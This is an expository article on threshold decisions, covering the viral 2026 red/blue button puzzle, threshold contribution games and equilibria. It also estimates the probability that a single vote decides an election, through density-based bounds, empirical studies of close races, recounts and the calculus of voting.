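# Threshold Decisions in Large Groups: Pivotal Choices and Collective Action

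## What is a threshold decision, and why is it puzzling?

A threshold decision is a choice that many people make separately, where a shared result happens if and only if at least a set number or share of them choose a given option. This result is called a *threshold outcome*. Examples include elections, crowdfunding campaigns, and petitions that need a minimum number of signatures. Economists and political scientists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's result depends on what others do. Decision theorists ask what one person should choose when unsure what the others will choose, and moral philosophers ask what that person owes to the others.

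### The button vote

A puzzle that spread across social media in the spring of 2026 is a bare example of this structure. The writer Tim Urban posted the best-known version on 24 April 2026, and Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* reproduces his wording. Every person alive must vote in secret by pressing a red or blue button. Nobody dies if "more than 50% of people press the blue button". If "less than 50%" do so, "only people who pressed the red button survive". Urban later clarified that even toddlers would choose without help, according to Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026). Know Your Meme traces the question to a Reddit poll in April 2023 and a Twitter poll that August, both of which used pills instead of buttons. Urban's post drew over 22.5 million views in three days, and most respondents to its poll chose blue.

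Urban's wording does not specify what happens if exactly half press blue. The pill version does, because those who choose blue die unless more than half choose it. Under that rule, in a world of exactly 8 billion people, at least 4,000,000,001 must press blue for those who press it to live. How one person's choice affects that person and everyone else therefore depends on how many of the other 7,999,999,999 people press blue.

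| | Fewer than 4 billion others press blue | Exactly 4 billion others press blue | More than 4 billion others press blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presser chooses red** | Presser lives, all blue pressers die | Presser lives, 4 billion blue pressers die | Everyone lives |
| **Presser chooses blue** | Presser dies with all other blue pressers | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

In *Pressing the Button*, an article on the vote, the philosopher Kreuder (2026) draws a similar grid with only two columns, one for a blue minority and one for a blue majority. Leaving out the middle column is understandable, since it covers only one of 8 billion possible counts, but it is the only column in which the presser's choice affects whether anyone else lives.

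Several commentators have reworded the rules without changing any entry in the table. Pirate Wires suggests a red button that does nothing and a blue button that kills whoever presses it, unless more than half press it too. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, does the same but sets the threshold at 51 percent, which taken literally would raise it by about 80 million presses. These descriptions make red look like staying out of a pointless gamble, while Urban's makes blue look like joining a rescue. Because the consequences are the same, anyone who finds the answer obvious in one wording and doubtful in the other is responding to the description.

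### The general model

In a threshold decision, *n* people each choose privately whether to contribute, and the outcome occurs if at least *k* of them do. Each contributor gives something up or takes a risk, while the whole group shares the outcome. In the button vote, *n* is 8 billion, *k* is 4,000,000,001, and contributing means pressing blue.

One person's choice decides whether the group reaches the threshold of *k* contributions only when *X*, the number of other people who contribute, is exactly *k* − 1. If *X* is *k* or more, the group reaches the threshold whether or not this person contributes. If *X* is *k* − 2 or less, the group misses it even if this person contributes, because the total is then at most *k* − 1.

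A *pivotal choice* is one that changes the outcome, given what everyone else chose. This happens at only one count of other contributors, and declining to contribute is pivotal at the same count. If exactly 4 billion others press blue, a person decides the vote by pressing either button, and pressing red results in 4 billion deaths. A person's *pivot probability* is the probability they assign to their choice being pivotal.

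Five neighbours want a footbridge, which they can build if at least three of them pay 10 each, and the finished bridge is worth 30 to each of the five. This is a *threshold contribution game*, in which each player chooses whether to pay a cost, and everyone benefits if enough players pay. A neighbour who pays when exactly two others do spends 10 and gains 30. At any other count, the 10 makes no difference, because the bridge either still isn't built or would have been built anyway. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, write the general case as a sequence of gains from switching to contribution, one for each possible number of other contributors. With benefit *b*, cost *c* and threshold *k*, the gain is −*c* at every count except *k* − 1, where it is *b* − *c*. If the benefit is no larger than the cost, even the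 pivotal contributor gains nothing by paying.

The model extends to the usual case, in which people have unequal amounts to give. In *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021), each person has an endowment and invests all or none of it, and the project succeeds if the total reaches a set sum. A person is then pivotal whenever the others fall short by no more than that person's endowment. If a bridge costs 100, a neighbour with 20 to give is pivotal when the others have raised at least 80 but less than 100, while a neighbour with 5 is pivotal only when they have raised at least 95 but less than 100. Bolle, in a paper on threshold games among unequal players, groups together yes-or-no choices of this kind, including voting, joining an enterprise and selling one's land for a golf resort.

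### Costs, risks and harms

Threshold decisions differ in when the contributor gives something up and in who bears the consequences. Giving money for the bridge is a *costly contribution* to a shared good, because the neighbour does not get it back if the project fails. Voting is also a costly contribution, because the voter spends half an hour at the polling station whether their candidate wins or loses.

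Pressing blue is a *risky contribution*, because a person who presses it survives if blue wins and dies if blue loses. Of the games Peña and colleagues discuss, the closest to the button vote is a variant of the threshold game in which contributors lose their contribution only if the group misses the threshold. In that variant, everybody gains when the group succeeds, including those who did not contribute. But in the button vote a red presser survives either way, so a blue victory benefits that person only to the extent that they value the lives of the others.

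The remaining form is a *small addition to a possible harm*. Suppose a shop orders chickens by the case of 25 and orders another case once it has sold 25. A customer who buys one chicken causes the shop to order another 25 if exactly 24 other people have bought one, and otherwise doesn't change the order. "Contributing" here means adding to the harm. The customer benefits from contributing, since they get their dinner however many others buy, while the harm falls on the birds. The threshold also recurs, at the 50th sale and the 75th, whereas an election has only one.

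The table below shows what the chooser gains by contributing, compared with not contributing. *L* is the value the presser puts on their own life, *V* is the value they put on the lives that a pivotal blue press saves, *g* is the customer's gain from buying a chicken, and *H* is the harm of one more case.

| Choice | Others fall two or more short | Others fall one short | Others reach the threshold alone |
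|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for the bridge | −*c* | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Pressing blue, counting only one's own life | −*L* | 0 | 0 |
| Pressing blue, counting others' lives too | −*L* | *V* | 0 |
| Buying a chicken, counting the harm | *g* | *g* − *H* | *g* |

### Expected value, dominance and equilibrium

People choosing privately don't know which column they are in. The standard way to decide under such uncertainty is to compare the *expected value* of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For the bridge, this means that paying is worthwhile, in money terms, if the pivot probability times the benefit exceeds the cost.

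Suppose a neighbour believes that each of the other four will independently pay with probability one half. Their choices can combine in 16 equally likely ways, and exactly two people pay in 6 of them, so the pivot probability is 6/16, or 0.375. Paying therefore brings an expected benefit of 0.375 × 30 = 11.25 for a cost of 10, a gain of 1.25 on average. If each of the others instead pays with probability 0.8, the chance that exactly two of them pay drops to about 0.15. The expected benefit falls to about 4.6, and paying loses about 5.4 on average. The fifth neighbour now has less to gain by paying because there is an 82 percent chance that the others will build the bridge without help.

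The same method applies to the button vote, though the stakes are hard to compare. A presser who cares about others has to compare *V* times the pivot probability with *L* times the probability that the others fall two or more votes short. Whether that comparison ever favours blue depends on how small the pivot probability is and how the presser weighs their own life against the lives of strangers.

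Some arguments for red try to avoid probabilities. A *weakly dominant choice* is never worse for the chooser than the alternative and is better in at least one case. If the presser counts only their own survival, red is weakly dominant, because red pressers live in all three columns of the first table and blue pressers die in one. Agarwal (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Red Button, Blue Button*. Either most of the others press blue and the presser's choice does not matter, or most press red and pressing red saves the presser's life.

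Agarwal adds in a footnote that the other votes might tie, in which case pressing blue would save people the presser values, but holds that red would still do better in expectation on most beliefs about how others vote. Pirate Wires makes an exception for someone whose mother chose blue and whose own press decides the vote. These exceptions matter because dominance has to hold in every case. If the presser gives any weight to the 4 billion people in the middle column, blue is better there, red is better in the left-hand column, and neither choice dominates. Agarwal's claim about expectation may well be correct, but it depends on numerical probabilities and values that a dominance argument does not need.

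Expected value and dominance concern a single chooser, whereas a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices by the whole group from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. For example, five people each press a red or blue button, and each cares only about their own survival. Everyone lives if at least three press blue; otherwise, only the blue pressers die. If all five press red, anyone who switches to blue dies, so universal red is an equilibrium. If one or two press blue, they die, and each would gain by switching, so those patterns are not equilibria. If three or more press blue, everyone lives and no one can gain by switching, so all of these patterns are equilibria. The pattern with exactly three is precarious because a blue presser could switch to red and still survive, while the other two would die.

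The bridge has a different set of equilibria. When nobody pays, a single payment would be wasted, so nobody has reason to start. When exactly three pay, each payer would lose 30 to save 10 by withdrawing, and the two who do not pay would gain nothing by joining in. When four or five pay, any one of them could stop and still have the bridge. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied games of this type with fixed contributions and found that having just enough contributors, which is the efficient number, is always an equilibrium. However, five neighbours can form ten different trios, each neighbour would prefer a trio that leaves them out, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which trio pays.

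If people can also choose how much to give, more outcomes are possible. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants shared a threshold of 84 recycled items, more than either could supply alone. Both participants giving nothing was an equilibrium, because a contribution from only one of them would have been wasted. Every division of the work that added up to exactly 84 was also an equilibrium.

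### Causal and statistical independence

The bridge calculation treated each neighbour's choice as a separate coin flip, and the dominance argument for red compared the two rows of the table one column at a time. Both rely on assumptions about how people's choices relate to each other. *Causal independence* means that no one's choice affects anyone else's. The private booth in the button vote guarantees this because nobody can see, persuade or punish anyone else, so a press in Lima has no effect on a press in Oslo.

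*Statistical independence* is a stronger condition, under which learning one person's choice does not change the probability of another's. The booth does not guarantee it. Suppose that all five people in the five-person vote grew up in the same town, which taught its children either to stick together or to look after themselves, and that an outsider thinks the two equally likely. People from the first sort of town press blue with probability 0.8, and people from the second with probability 0.2. Before seeing any votes, the outsider thinks each person has a one-half chance of pressing blue. If the outsider then learns that one of them pressed blue, the chance for each of the others rises to 0.68. This happens even though no vote influences another, because the first vote is evidence about the upbringing all five share.

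Agarwal observes that the case for red treats one's own choice as independent of the others' choices, a background assumption of game theory that not everyone accepts. An outsider can reasonably treat one person's vote as evidence of how the next person will vote. It is far less clear whether someone deciding what to press can treat their own choice as evidence in the same way.

### The puzzle

Soave argues that the world's population is so large, and one press so unlikely to tip the count, that all anyone can do is guarantee their own survival. He compares the case to that of his editor in chief, who does not vote in presidential elections because a single vote has no practical effect on who wins. Kreuder agrees that a deciding press is nearly a statistical impossibility, but points out that the billions of people who make it so unlikely are also the people whose lives may be at stake.

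Soave's point about one presser is equally true of every other presser, which creates a puzzle. Suppose 3 billion people press blue, 5 billion press red, and the 3 billion die. Each red presser can truthfully say that pressing blue would have saved nobody and added one more death. Yet if 1,000,000,001 of them had pressed blue, everyone would have lived. No single one of those choices affected anyone else, but together they led to 3 billion deaths.

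Suppose that 5 billion people press blue and everyone lives. This is an *overdetermined outcome*, one produced by more choices than it needed, so that no single choice was necessary. Any one blue presser could have pressed red without harming anybody. Soave emphasizes a further oddity of the button vote, that everyone would also have lived if all 5 billion had pressed red instead. A blue majority protects people only from the consequences of pressing blue, and it is worth having only because somebody, perhaps a toddler, was always going to press blue.

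Elections don't have that oddity, but they share the rest of the puzzle. When a candidate wins by 100,000 votes, no single voter could have changed the result by staying home, yet the result came entirely from what the voters did.

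## How likely is it that one choice decides the outcome?

A person's pivot probability depends on the size of the group and on what that person believes about the others, and the beliefs can matter far more than the size. In a referendum with 10,000,001 voters, where the measure passes if at least 5,000,001 vote yes, a voter is pivotal if exactly 5,000,000 of the others vote yes.

### Three beliefs about ten million voters

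Suppose the voter treats each of the 10 million others as tossing a fair coin. The chance of exactly 5 million yes votes is then the number of ways to pick 5 million people out of 10 million, divided by the number of possible patterns of votes, which is 2 to the power of 10 million. For any large even number *n* of other voters, the chance of an even split is very close to √(2/(π*n*)). For 10 million, it is about 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

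Now suppose the coin lands on yes with probability 50.5 percent. This multiplies the probability of any particular pattern with 5 million votes on each side by 0.9999 (4 × 0.505 × 0.495) raised to the power of 5 million, which is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The pivot probability therefore drops from 1 in 4,000 to about 10⁻²²¹.

A voter who has read a few polls might instead expect the yes share among the others to fall between 40 and 60 percent, with every share in that range equally likely. The range contains about 2 million possible yes counts, and the voter's choice is pivotal at only one of them, so the probability of being pivotal is about 1 in 2 million.

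| Belief about the 10 million others | Pivot probability | Chance that yes gets no more than half of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes yes with probability 50% | 1 in 4,000 | About 50% |
| Each votes yes with probability 50.5% | About 10⁻²²¹ | About 10⁻²¹⁹ |
| Yes share equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60% | 1 in 2 million | About 50% |

*Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) points out that earlier writers used the coin-flip model to reach opposite conclusions. Banzhaf (1965) assumed that each voter was exactly 50 percent likely to choose either candidate, and found that one vote had roughly a 1 in √*n* chance of deciding an election with *n* voters. Brennan (2011) assumed that each voter was 50.5 percent likely to choose one particular candidate, and got something like 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an election with as many voters as the 2004 US presidential election.

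### Why the coin-flip model fails

In the coin-flip model, the yes count in a large group almost always falls close to its expected value. If 10 million people each vote by tossing a fair coin, the yes count lands within about 3,100 votes of 5 million in 19 elections out of 20. If each person instead has a 50.5% chance of voting yes, the expected count rises to 5,050,000, and the pivotal count of 5 million is more than 30 standard deviations below it.

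Barnett (2020) calculates in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that, under Brennan's version, with 122,293,322 voters and a leader on 50.5 percent, the trailing candidate's chance of winning or tying is below 10⁻²⁶⁵². Nobody should be that sure of the result when one point separates the candidates. Ord notes that in 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in Nunawading Province.

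The fair-coin model, by contrast, overstates the chance that one vote is decisive. With 1 million fair-coin voters, the margin would usually be no more than about 1,000 votes, but Gelman and Katz (2001) observe in *How Much Does a Vote Count?* that very few real elections of that size are so close.

Both versions assume that the votes are statistically independent and that the person making the calculation knows the average probability exactly. If votes are independent, millions of individual quirks cancel out. But many real voters read the same newspapers, support the same parties and live through the same recessions, so whatever surprises a pollster about one voter probably holds for many others. And no poll can measure the average to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

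Dropping the assumption that the voter knows the average is enough to repair the model. Suppose each vote is still a coin toss, but the voter thinks the coins' common bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. For this voter, the votes are no longer statistically independent, because each yes vote would be evidence that the coins lean towards yes, just as one blue press was evidence about the town where all five pressers grew up. If the bias were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, every count of yes votes from 0 to 10 million would have the same probability, 1 in 10,000,001. Narrowing the range to a fifth of its width makes each count well inside it five times as likely, so the pivotal count again has a probability of about 1 in 2 million. This probability now depends only on the voter's uncertainty about the average, and no longer on the randomness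 of the individual tosses.

### The density rule

The same reasoning works for a belief of any shape. Draw the belief as a smooth curve over all the shares from 0 to 100 percent, with a total area of 1 beneath it. The height of the curve at the share needed for success is the *belief density at the threshold*. Among *n* other people, the possible shares lie 1/*n* apart, so each possible count takes up a strip of the curve 1/*n* wide. The area of the strip at the threshold is the probability of the pivotal count:

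pivot probability ≈ belief density at the threshold ÷ *n*

In a group of 10 million, the chance that one choice decides the outcome is roughly the height of the probability curve at the threshold divided by 10 million. A belief spread evenly over a fifth of the range has a height of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the chance is 1 in 2 million. The fair-coin curve is about 2,500 high at its peak, which gives a chance of about 1 in 4,000 if the threshold is there.

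Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) did the early work on this rule. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) describes Chamberlain and Rothschild's voters as independent draws from an uncertain distribution, which is the repaired coin model above.

The density rule also predicts how the chance of casting a decisive vote shrinks as the number of voters, *n*, grows. The fair-coin curve gets taller and narrower with more voters, so making the electorate 100 times larger cuts the chance only tenfold. If the curve's width instead reflects polling error and late news, which do not fade as the electorate grows, the chance falls a hundredfold. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) compared the two predictions with results from a range of American and European elections. The chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional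 to 1/*n*, in line with the second prediction.

Forecasts supply the density in practice. Gelman and Katz give the example of a town with 10,000 voters, where a forecaster expects one candidate to get 54 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. A bell curve with that centre and width is about 5.5 high at 50 percent, so the pivot probability is about 1 in 1,800. (They print the result as 0.0055, but their formula gives 0.00055.)

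The density can also be estimated from how much a forecast's win probability changes when the predicted vote share changes. According to *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing in predicted vote* (2024), a blog post from that year's US presidential campaign, moving a candidate's predicted share by 0.4 percentage points moved their chance of winning by about 10 points. The outcomes that switched between losing and winning covered a band 0.004 wide and had a total probability of 0.1, so the belief density there was about 25. In a simple majority vote among 10 million people, that density would mean a pivot probability of 1 in 400,000.

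In the button vote with 8 billion people, a presser who thinks blue's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent has a 1 in 8 billion chance of being pivotal. For a presser who expects a close vote, with blue's share equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the chance is 1 in 1.6 billion. Someone certain that blue will get between 55 and 75 percent assigns zero probability to being pivotal, because that range excludes the threshold.

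A recurring threshold differs from a single one because the probabilities of being pivotal at each threshold add up. At a shop that reorders after every 25 chickens sold, about one in every 25 possible sales totals is pivotal. A customer who has no idea how many chickens the shop will sell therefore has about a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, however busy the shop is.

### A floor under the chance

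People who distrust their estimate of the density can still calculate a minimum pivot probability. Ord does this with one assumption about the shape of the density curve, that it has a single peak.

The threshold divides the possible counts into those where the measure passes and those where it fails, and the peak can lie on only one side. On the other side, the probabilities never fall as the counts approach the threshold. The pivotal count is therefore at least as probable as the average count on that side. The side's total probability is the chance of one of the two results, so it cannot be less than *p*, the chance of the less likely one. In a simple majority vote each side contains about *n*/2 counts. Spreading a probability of at least *p* over *n*/2 counts gives an average of at least 2*p*/*n*, so:

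pivot probability ≥ 2*p*/*n*

If both results are equally likely, the probability that one choice decides the outcome is at least 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of other people choosing. If the underdog in an election has a 10 percent chance of winning, the probability is at least 1/(5*n*), or 1 in 50 million with 10 million other voters.

A supermajority requirement changes only the number of possible vote counts on each side of the threshold. If a measure needs a share *m* of the votes, with *m* above one half, the longer side has *nm* counts, and in the worst case the probability is spread along that side. The lower bound on the chance that one vote is decisive becomes *p*/(*nm*). With 10 million other voters, a two-thirds requirement and a 10 percent chance of passing, this bound is about 1 in 67 million. If the threshold is below one half, as when a petition needs signatures from 5 percent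 of residents, the longer side lies above the threshold, and 1 − *m* replaces *m*.

Ord also applies the floor twice to elections in which each constituency chooses a representative and the representatives choose a leader. If a constituency has *n*₁ voters and the local underdog has a 25 percent chance of winning, the floor on the chance that one vote decides the constituency is 1/(2*n*₁). If the country has *n*₂ constituencies of equal size and the national underdog has a 10 percent chance when that constituency is tied, the floor on the chance that the constituency decides the leader is 1/(5*n*₂). Multiplying the two gives a floor of 1/(10*N*), where *N* is the total number of voters.

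The chances in the formula must all be of the same kind, either one person's beliefs or one model's forecasts. A person who believes that the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning must also accept a pivot probability of at least 1/(5*n*), and a forecasting model that gives the underdog 10 percent implies the same minimum. This minimum is far lower where the result is nearly certain. In the discussion below *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a blog post about Ord's argument, the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that 15 to 20 million Californians vote for president, yet forecasters put the chance of a tie there far below 1 in 20 million. That is consistent with Ord's minimum, because the Republican candidate has almost no chance of carrying California.

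### Narrow upsets

Ord's floor is low because it allows that an underdog who wins could be as likely to get 95 percent of the vote as 51 percent. Barnett independently developed a similar argument that rules this out, using two premises. The first, *Partial Unimodality*, is that the favourite is at least as likely to get exactly half of the other people's votes as any particular smaller share. The second, *Narrow Upsets*, is that if the favourite doesn't win a majority, there is at least an even chance that they finish within 10 percentage points of their opponent.

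Barnett's example has 1,000,001 citizens, one of whom is deciding whether to vote while the other million are certain to. The underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning. Narrow Upsets then implies at least a 5 percent chance that the favourite gets between 45 and 50 percent of the million votes. That range contains 50,000 possible vote counts, and by Partial Unimodality a tie is at least as probable as any other count in the range. The probability of a tie is therefore at least 0.05 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 1 million, just above one divided by the number of citizens.

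If *u* is the underdog's chance of winning and *N* is the number of citizens, Barnett's lower bound is 10*u*/*N*. This is five times Ord's because Barnett assigns half of that chance to a tenth of the vote counts at which the underdog wins.

| Underdog's chance of winning | Ord's floor, 10 million voters | Barnett's floor, 10 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
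| 30% | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million |

Barnett checked Narrow Upsets against US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, taking the leader in the polling average as the favourite. The favourite lost 12 times and came within 10 points of the winner in all but one of those races, Kansas in 2014. Barnett also argues that voting is often worthwhile, which depends on the stakes as well as the chance that one vote decides the outcome.

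### Beliefs with two peaks

Barnett's conclusion requires Partial Unimodality. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, Liron and Enoch (2023) accept Narrow Upsets and the arithmetic but argue that Partial Unimodality fails in realistic elections. Their examples involve a candidate, Daisy, who is polling at 52 percent.

In *Systematic Mistake*, part of the population is hard for pollsters to reach. Daisy will get about 52 percent of the vote if the pollsters have solved this problem and about 48 percent if they have not. In *Last-Minute Event*, a terrorist attack just before the election would turn 4 percent of the voters against her because she is the more dovish candidate. In *Guru*, 4 percent of the population vote as a spiritual leader tells them, and the leader may switch candidates. In each case, 48 percent may be more likely than 50, and the belief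 curve dips at 50 percent, where Barnett needs it to be high.

Some evidence supports the examples. Liron and Enoch cite research on the 2016 US presidential election, which suggests that some polls underrepresented white voters without college degrees and that late deciders swung to Donald Trump. They also cite forecaster Nate Silver's model of the 2014 Senate elections, in which Republicans were most likely to hold 52 seats but more likely to hold 49 or 50 than 51. This forecast is weaker evidence, because a dip in the probability distribution of a party's seats across many states does not imply a dip in the distribution of any one candidate's vote share.

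Barnett had already conceded that two peaks are possible, for instance if a voter sees one poll at 55 percent and another at 45 and suspects that one of them is a fraud. In correspondence that Liron and Enoch report, he replied that errors of this sort may be rare and small, and may roughly cancel out. He added that where the favourite's lead is about as large as the possible error, the second peak falls on the threshold itself and makes a tie more likely. Liron and Enoch doubt that many elections fit this description, and respond with another example, *Close-Call Incentive*. Daisy's opponent belongs to a minority that seldom votes but would turn out in large numbers if the polls showed a close race, so a large shift happens only when the lead is small.

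Barnett's remaining reply is that voters rarely know their own election has a second peak, and that the chance that matters is the one from the voter's point of view. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of a probability curve may differ in kind from uncertainty about the result, and that a voter may know enough about a particular race to expect a dip. But if pivot probability is defined by the chooser's own beliefs, Barnett seems to be right. A voter who suspects a second peak but does not know where it lies has to average over its possible positions, which tends to fill in the dip.

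A dip at 50 percent also has to be deep to push the pivot probability below Barnett's floor of 1/*n*. Suppose a voter expects either about 52 percent or about 48 percent for Daisy, with a bell curve of uncertainty around each. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2 points or more, the two merge into a single peak. With a standard deviation of 1 point there are two peaks, but the density at 50 percent is still about 5.4, more than five times what Barnett needs. The density falls below 1, and the pivot probability below 1/*n*, only when the standard deviation is under about 0.7 points, roughly the sampling error of a flawless poll of 5,000 people. A voter who trusts the polls that much, apart from one possible error of known size, has a good reason to reject Barnett's floor.

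Ord has a reply for people who expect a landslide but don't know for whom. Suppose a voter thinks that either candidate A or candidate B has a 95 percent chance of winning, and in each case the voter's probability distribution over vote totals has a single peak. The underdog then has a 5 percent chance in either case, so the pivot probability is at least 1/(10*n*).

### Estimates for real elections

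Counting close elections gives an estimate that doesn't depend on an assumed probability curve. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) collected the results of 16,577 elections to the US Congress and 40,036 to state legislatures. One in every 89,000 votes in the congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote, as did one in every 15,000 in the state elections. Such results were less common in larger electorates, and an earlier version of the study found that very close elections were rarer than the coin-flip model predicts.

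The congressional figure depends on a single race, which a Democrat won in New York's 36th district in 1910 by 20,685 votes to 20,684. It was the only congressional race in 94 years with a one-vote margin, according to 1440 WROK's *Does One Vote Make a Difference*, a radio station's summary of the study. The state figure depends on seven races. A second such congressional race would have doubled the estimate, so some researchers count all the elections decided by, say, fewer than 1,000 votes and scale the number down, assuming that every small margin is about equally common.

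There have been too few US presidential elections to estimate the chance of a decisive vote by counting past cases. Most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so a vote decides the presidency only if the state is tied and the national result depends on that state. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) used forecasts for each state to estimate that the chance is about 1 in 10 million in close elections such as that of 1992, and that it varies tenfold among states.

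In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used polls from late October to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. They simulated the election 10,000 times, allowing errors to be correlated across states. For each state, they calculated the proportion of simulations in which its electoral votes were needed to win. Within those simulations, they calculated the average and spread of the state's vote margin, fitted a bell-shaped curve, and found its height at a margin of zero. They multiplied this height by the proportion to get the chance that a vote in that state would decide the election.

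Voters had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the US presidential election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. It depended on how likely a state's electoral votes were to be needed and how likely the state was to tie if they were, and a state could rank high on one and low on the other. California's 55 electoral votes had an 18 percent chance of being needed, but the chance of a tie there was then only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's had less than a 1 percent chance of being needed, but the chance of a tie there was then 1 in 70,000.

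Gelman, Silver and Edlin allowed for shocks by fitting a curve with fatter tails than the usual bell curve. This barely affected the estimates for close states, moving Ohio from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. In the District of Columbia, which votes overwhelmingly Democratic, it raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹². Estimates for lopsided contests therefore depend mostly on assumptions about events nobody has observed, although both figures are negligible.

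A forecaster who posts as pakremp repeated the calculation for the 2016 US presidential election. The chance that one vote would decide it was about 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado and 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania, but 1 in 30 billion in Wyoming and Oklahoma.

*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) uses a published experiment with Silver's forecast. In the forecast, adding 1 point to Kamala Harris's margin in Pennsylvania, about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by about 2 percentage points. Dividing 0.02 by 68,000 gives a chance of 1 in 3.4 million for each extra vote. Across the seven swing states, the figure was about 1 in 6 million. Persuading someone to switch sides counts double because it moves the margin by two votes instead of one.

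Neyman made that estimate about two months before the election. A week before the election, he got about 1 in 1 million for Pennsylvania, and another forecaster got 1 in 874,000. A near tie had become more likely because the polls were still close and had less time to change. With 99 percent of the votes counted, Trump led in Pennsylvania by about 129,000. The estimates described what a voter could reasonably believe beforehand, so that margin doesn't refute them. They also treat turnout as given, although it would change if everyone used such calculations to decide whether to vote.

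### Recounts

A few months after the disputed 2000 count in Florida, Gelman and Katz showed that the possibility of recounts and lawsuits hardly changes the probability that one vote decides a large election. Their result answers the common objection that no single vote ever does, because judges or officials would settle an election with a one-vote margin.

Suppose that in the referendum with 10 million other voters and a yes share between 40 and 60 percent, a dispute breaks out whenever the true count is close to a tie. The chance that officials declare a win for yes rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a band of 1,000 counts. No vote inside the band settles the result, but each one shifts the chance of a yes win by 1 in 1,000. The probability that the count lands in the band is 1,000 ÷ 2 million, or 1 in 2,000. The probability that one vote changes the outcome is therefore 1/2,000 × 1/1,000,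 or 1 in 2 million, the same as with perfect counting.

The chance that yes wins need not rise steadily across the band. For example, a law might order a recount whenever the margin is below some figure, so that a single vote could trigger or avoid one. The small effects still add up to 1, because the chance that yes wins goes from 0 at one end of the band to 1 at the other. The calculation requires only that the voter consider all margins in the band about equally likely. Gelman and Katz consider this reasonable because disputes arise within about a tenth of a percentage point of a tie, while forecasts of the margin are uncertain by around 2 points.

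The calculation breaks down if the count has no influence on who takes office. A commenter on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* imagines an intelligence analyst who discovers, the day before an election, that a foreign state controls the voting machines in Florida. Florida's voters may be evenly divided, but the analyst's chance of casting a decisive vote there has fallen to zero.

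## Is a tiny chance of deciding worth acting on?

In 2008, a voter in New Mexico had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding who became president. Whether such a chance is worth half an hour at a polling station depends on how much the result matters and whose gains the voter counts.

The economist Anthony Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), assumed that voters count only their own gains. Lane (2025), in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, summarises the reasoning that scholars took from Downs: one vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that it brings the voter very little expected benefit, so the voter does better to spend the time on something else. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put this into a formula in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968):

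R = PB − C + D

Here *R* is the voter's net reward for voting, *P* is the pivot probability, *B* is what the voter gains if the preferred side wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. *D* is the satisfaction of having done one's duty, which the voter gets whatever the result.

Suppose voting takes $10 worth of time, and the preferred candidate's tax plan would save the voter $5,000. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 10 million, the expected benefit, *PB*, is a twentieth of a cent. The plan would have to save the voter more than $100 million for *PB* to exceed $10. Without *D*, a self-interested voter would stay home, yet millions of people vote.

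Adding *D* makes the formula fit the turnout, but a large enough *D* would fit any turnout. Philosophers have suggested several meanings for *D*, such as expressing one's preferences, sharing in a winning effort or showing respect for democracy. None of these depends on the chance of deciding the outcome, so they leave open whether that chance is itself a reason to vote.

### Counting what everyone gains

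Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), kept the pivot probability *P* but changed the benefit *B*. For a voter who cares about everyone the result affects, *B* is the average gain per person, *b*, times the number of people affected, *N*. *P* is the belief density at the threshold divided by the number of other voters, *n*. If everyone affected also votes, *N* and *n* are almost equal, so *PB* is approximately the density times *b*.

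In the referendum with 10 million other voters and a yes share anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the density is 5 and the pivot probability is 1 in 2 million. If a yes result is worth $100 to the average person, it is worth $1 billion in all, and a yes vote has an expected benefit of $500. In a town of 10,000 with the same beliefs and average gain, the total is only $1 million, but the pivot probability is 1 in 2,000, so the expected benefit is again $500. An election also affects children and people who don't vote, so *N* is usually larger than *n* and the expected benefit is correspondingly higher.

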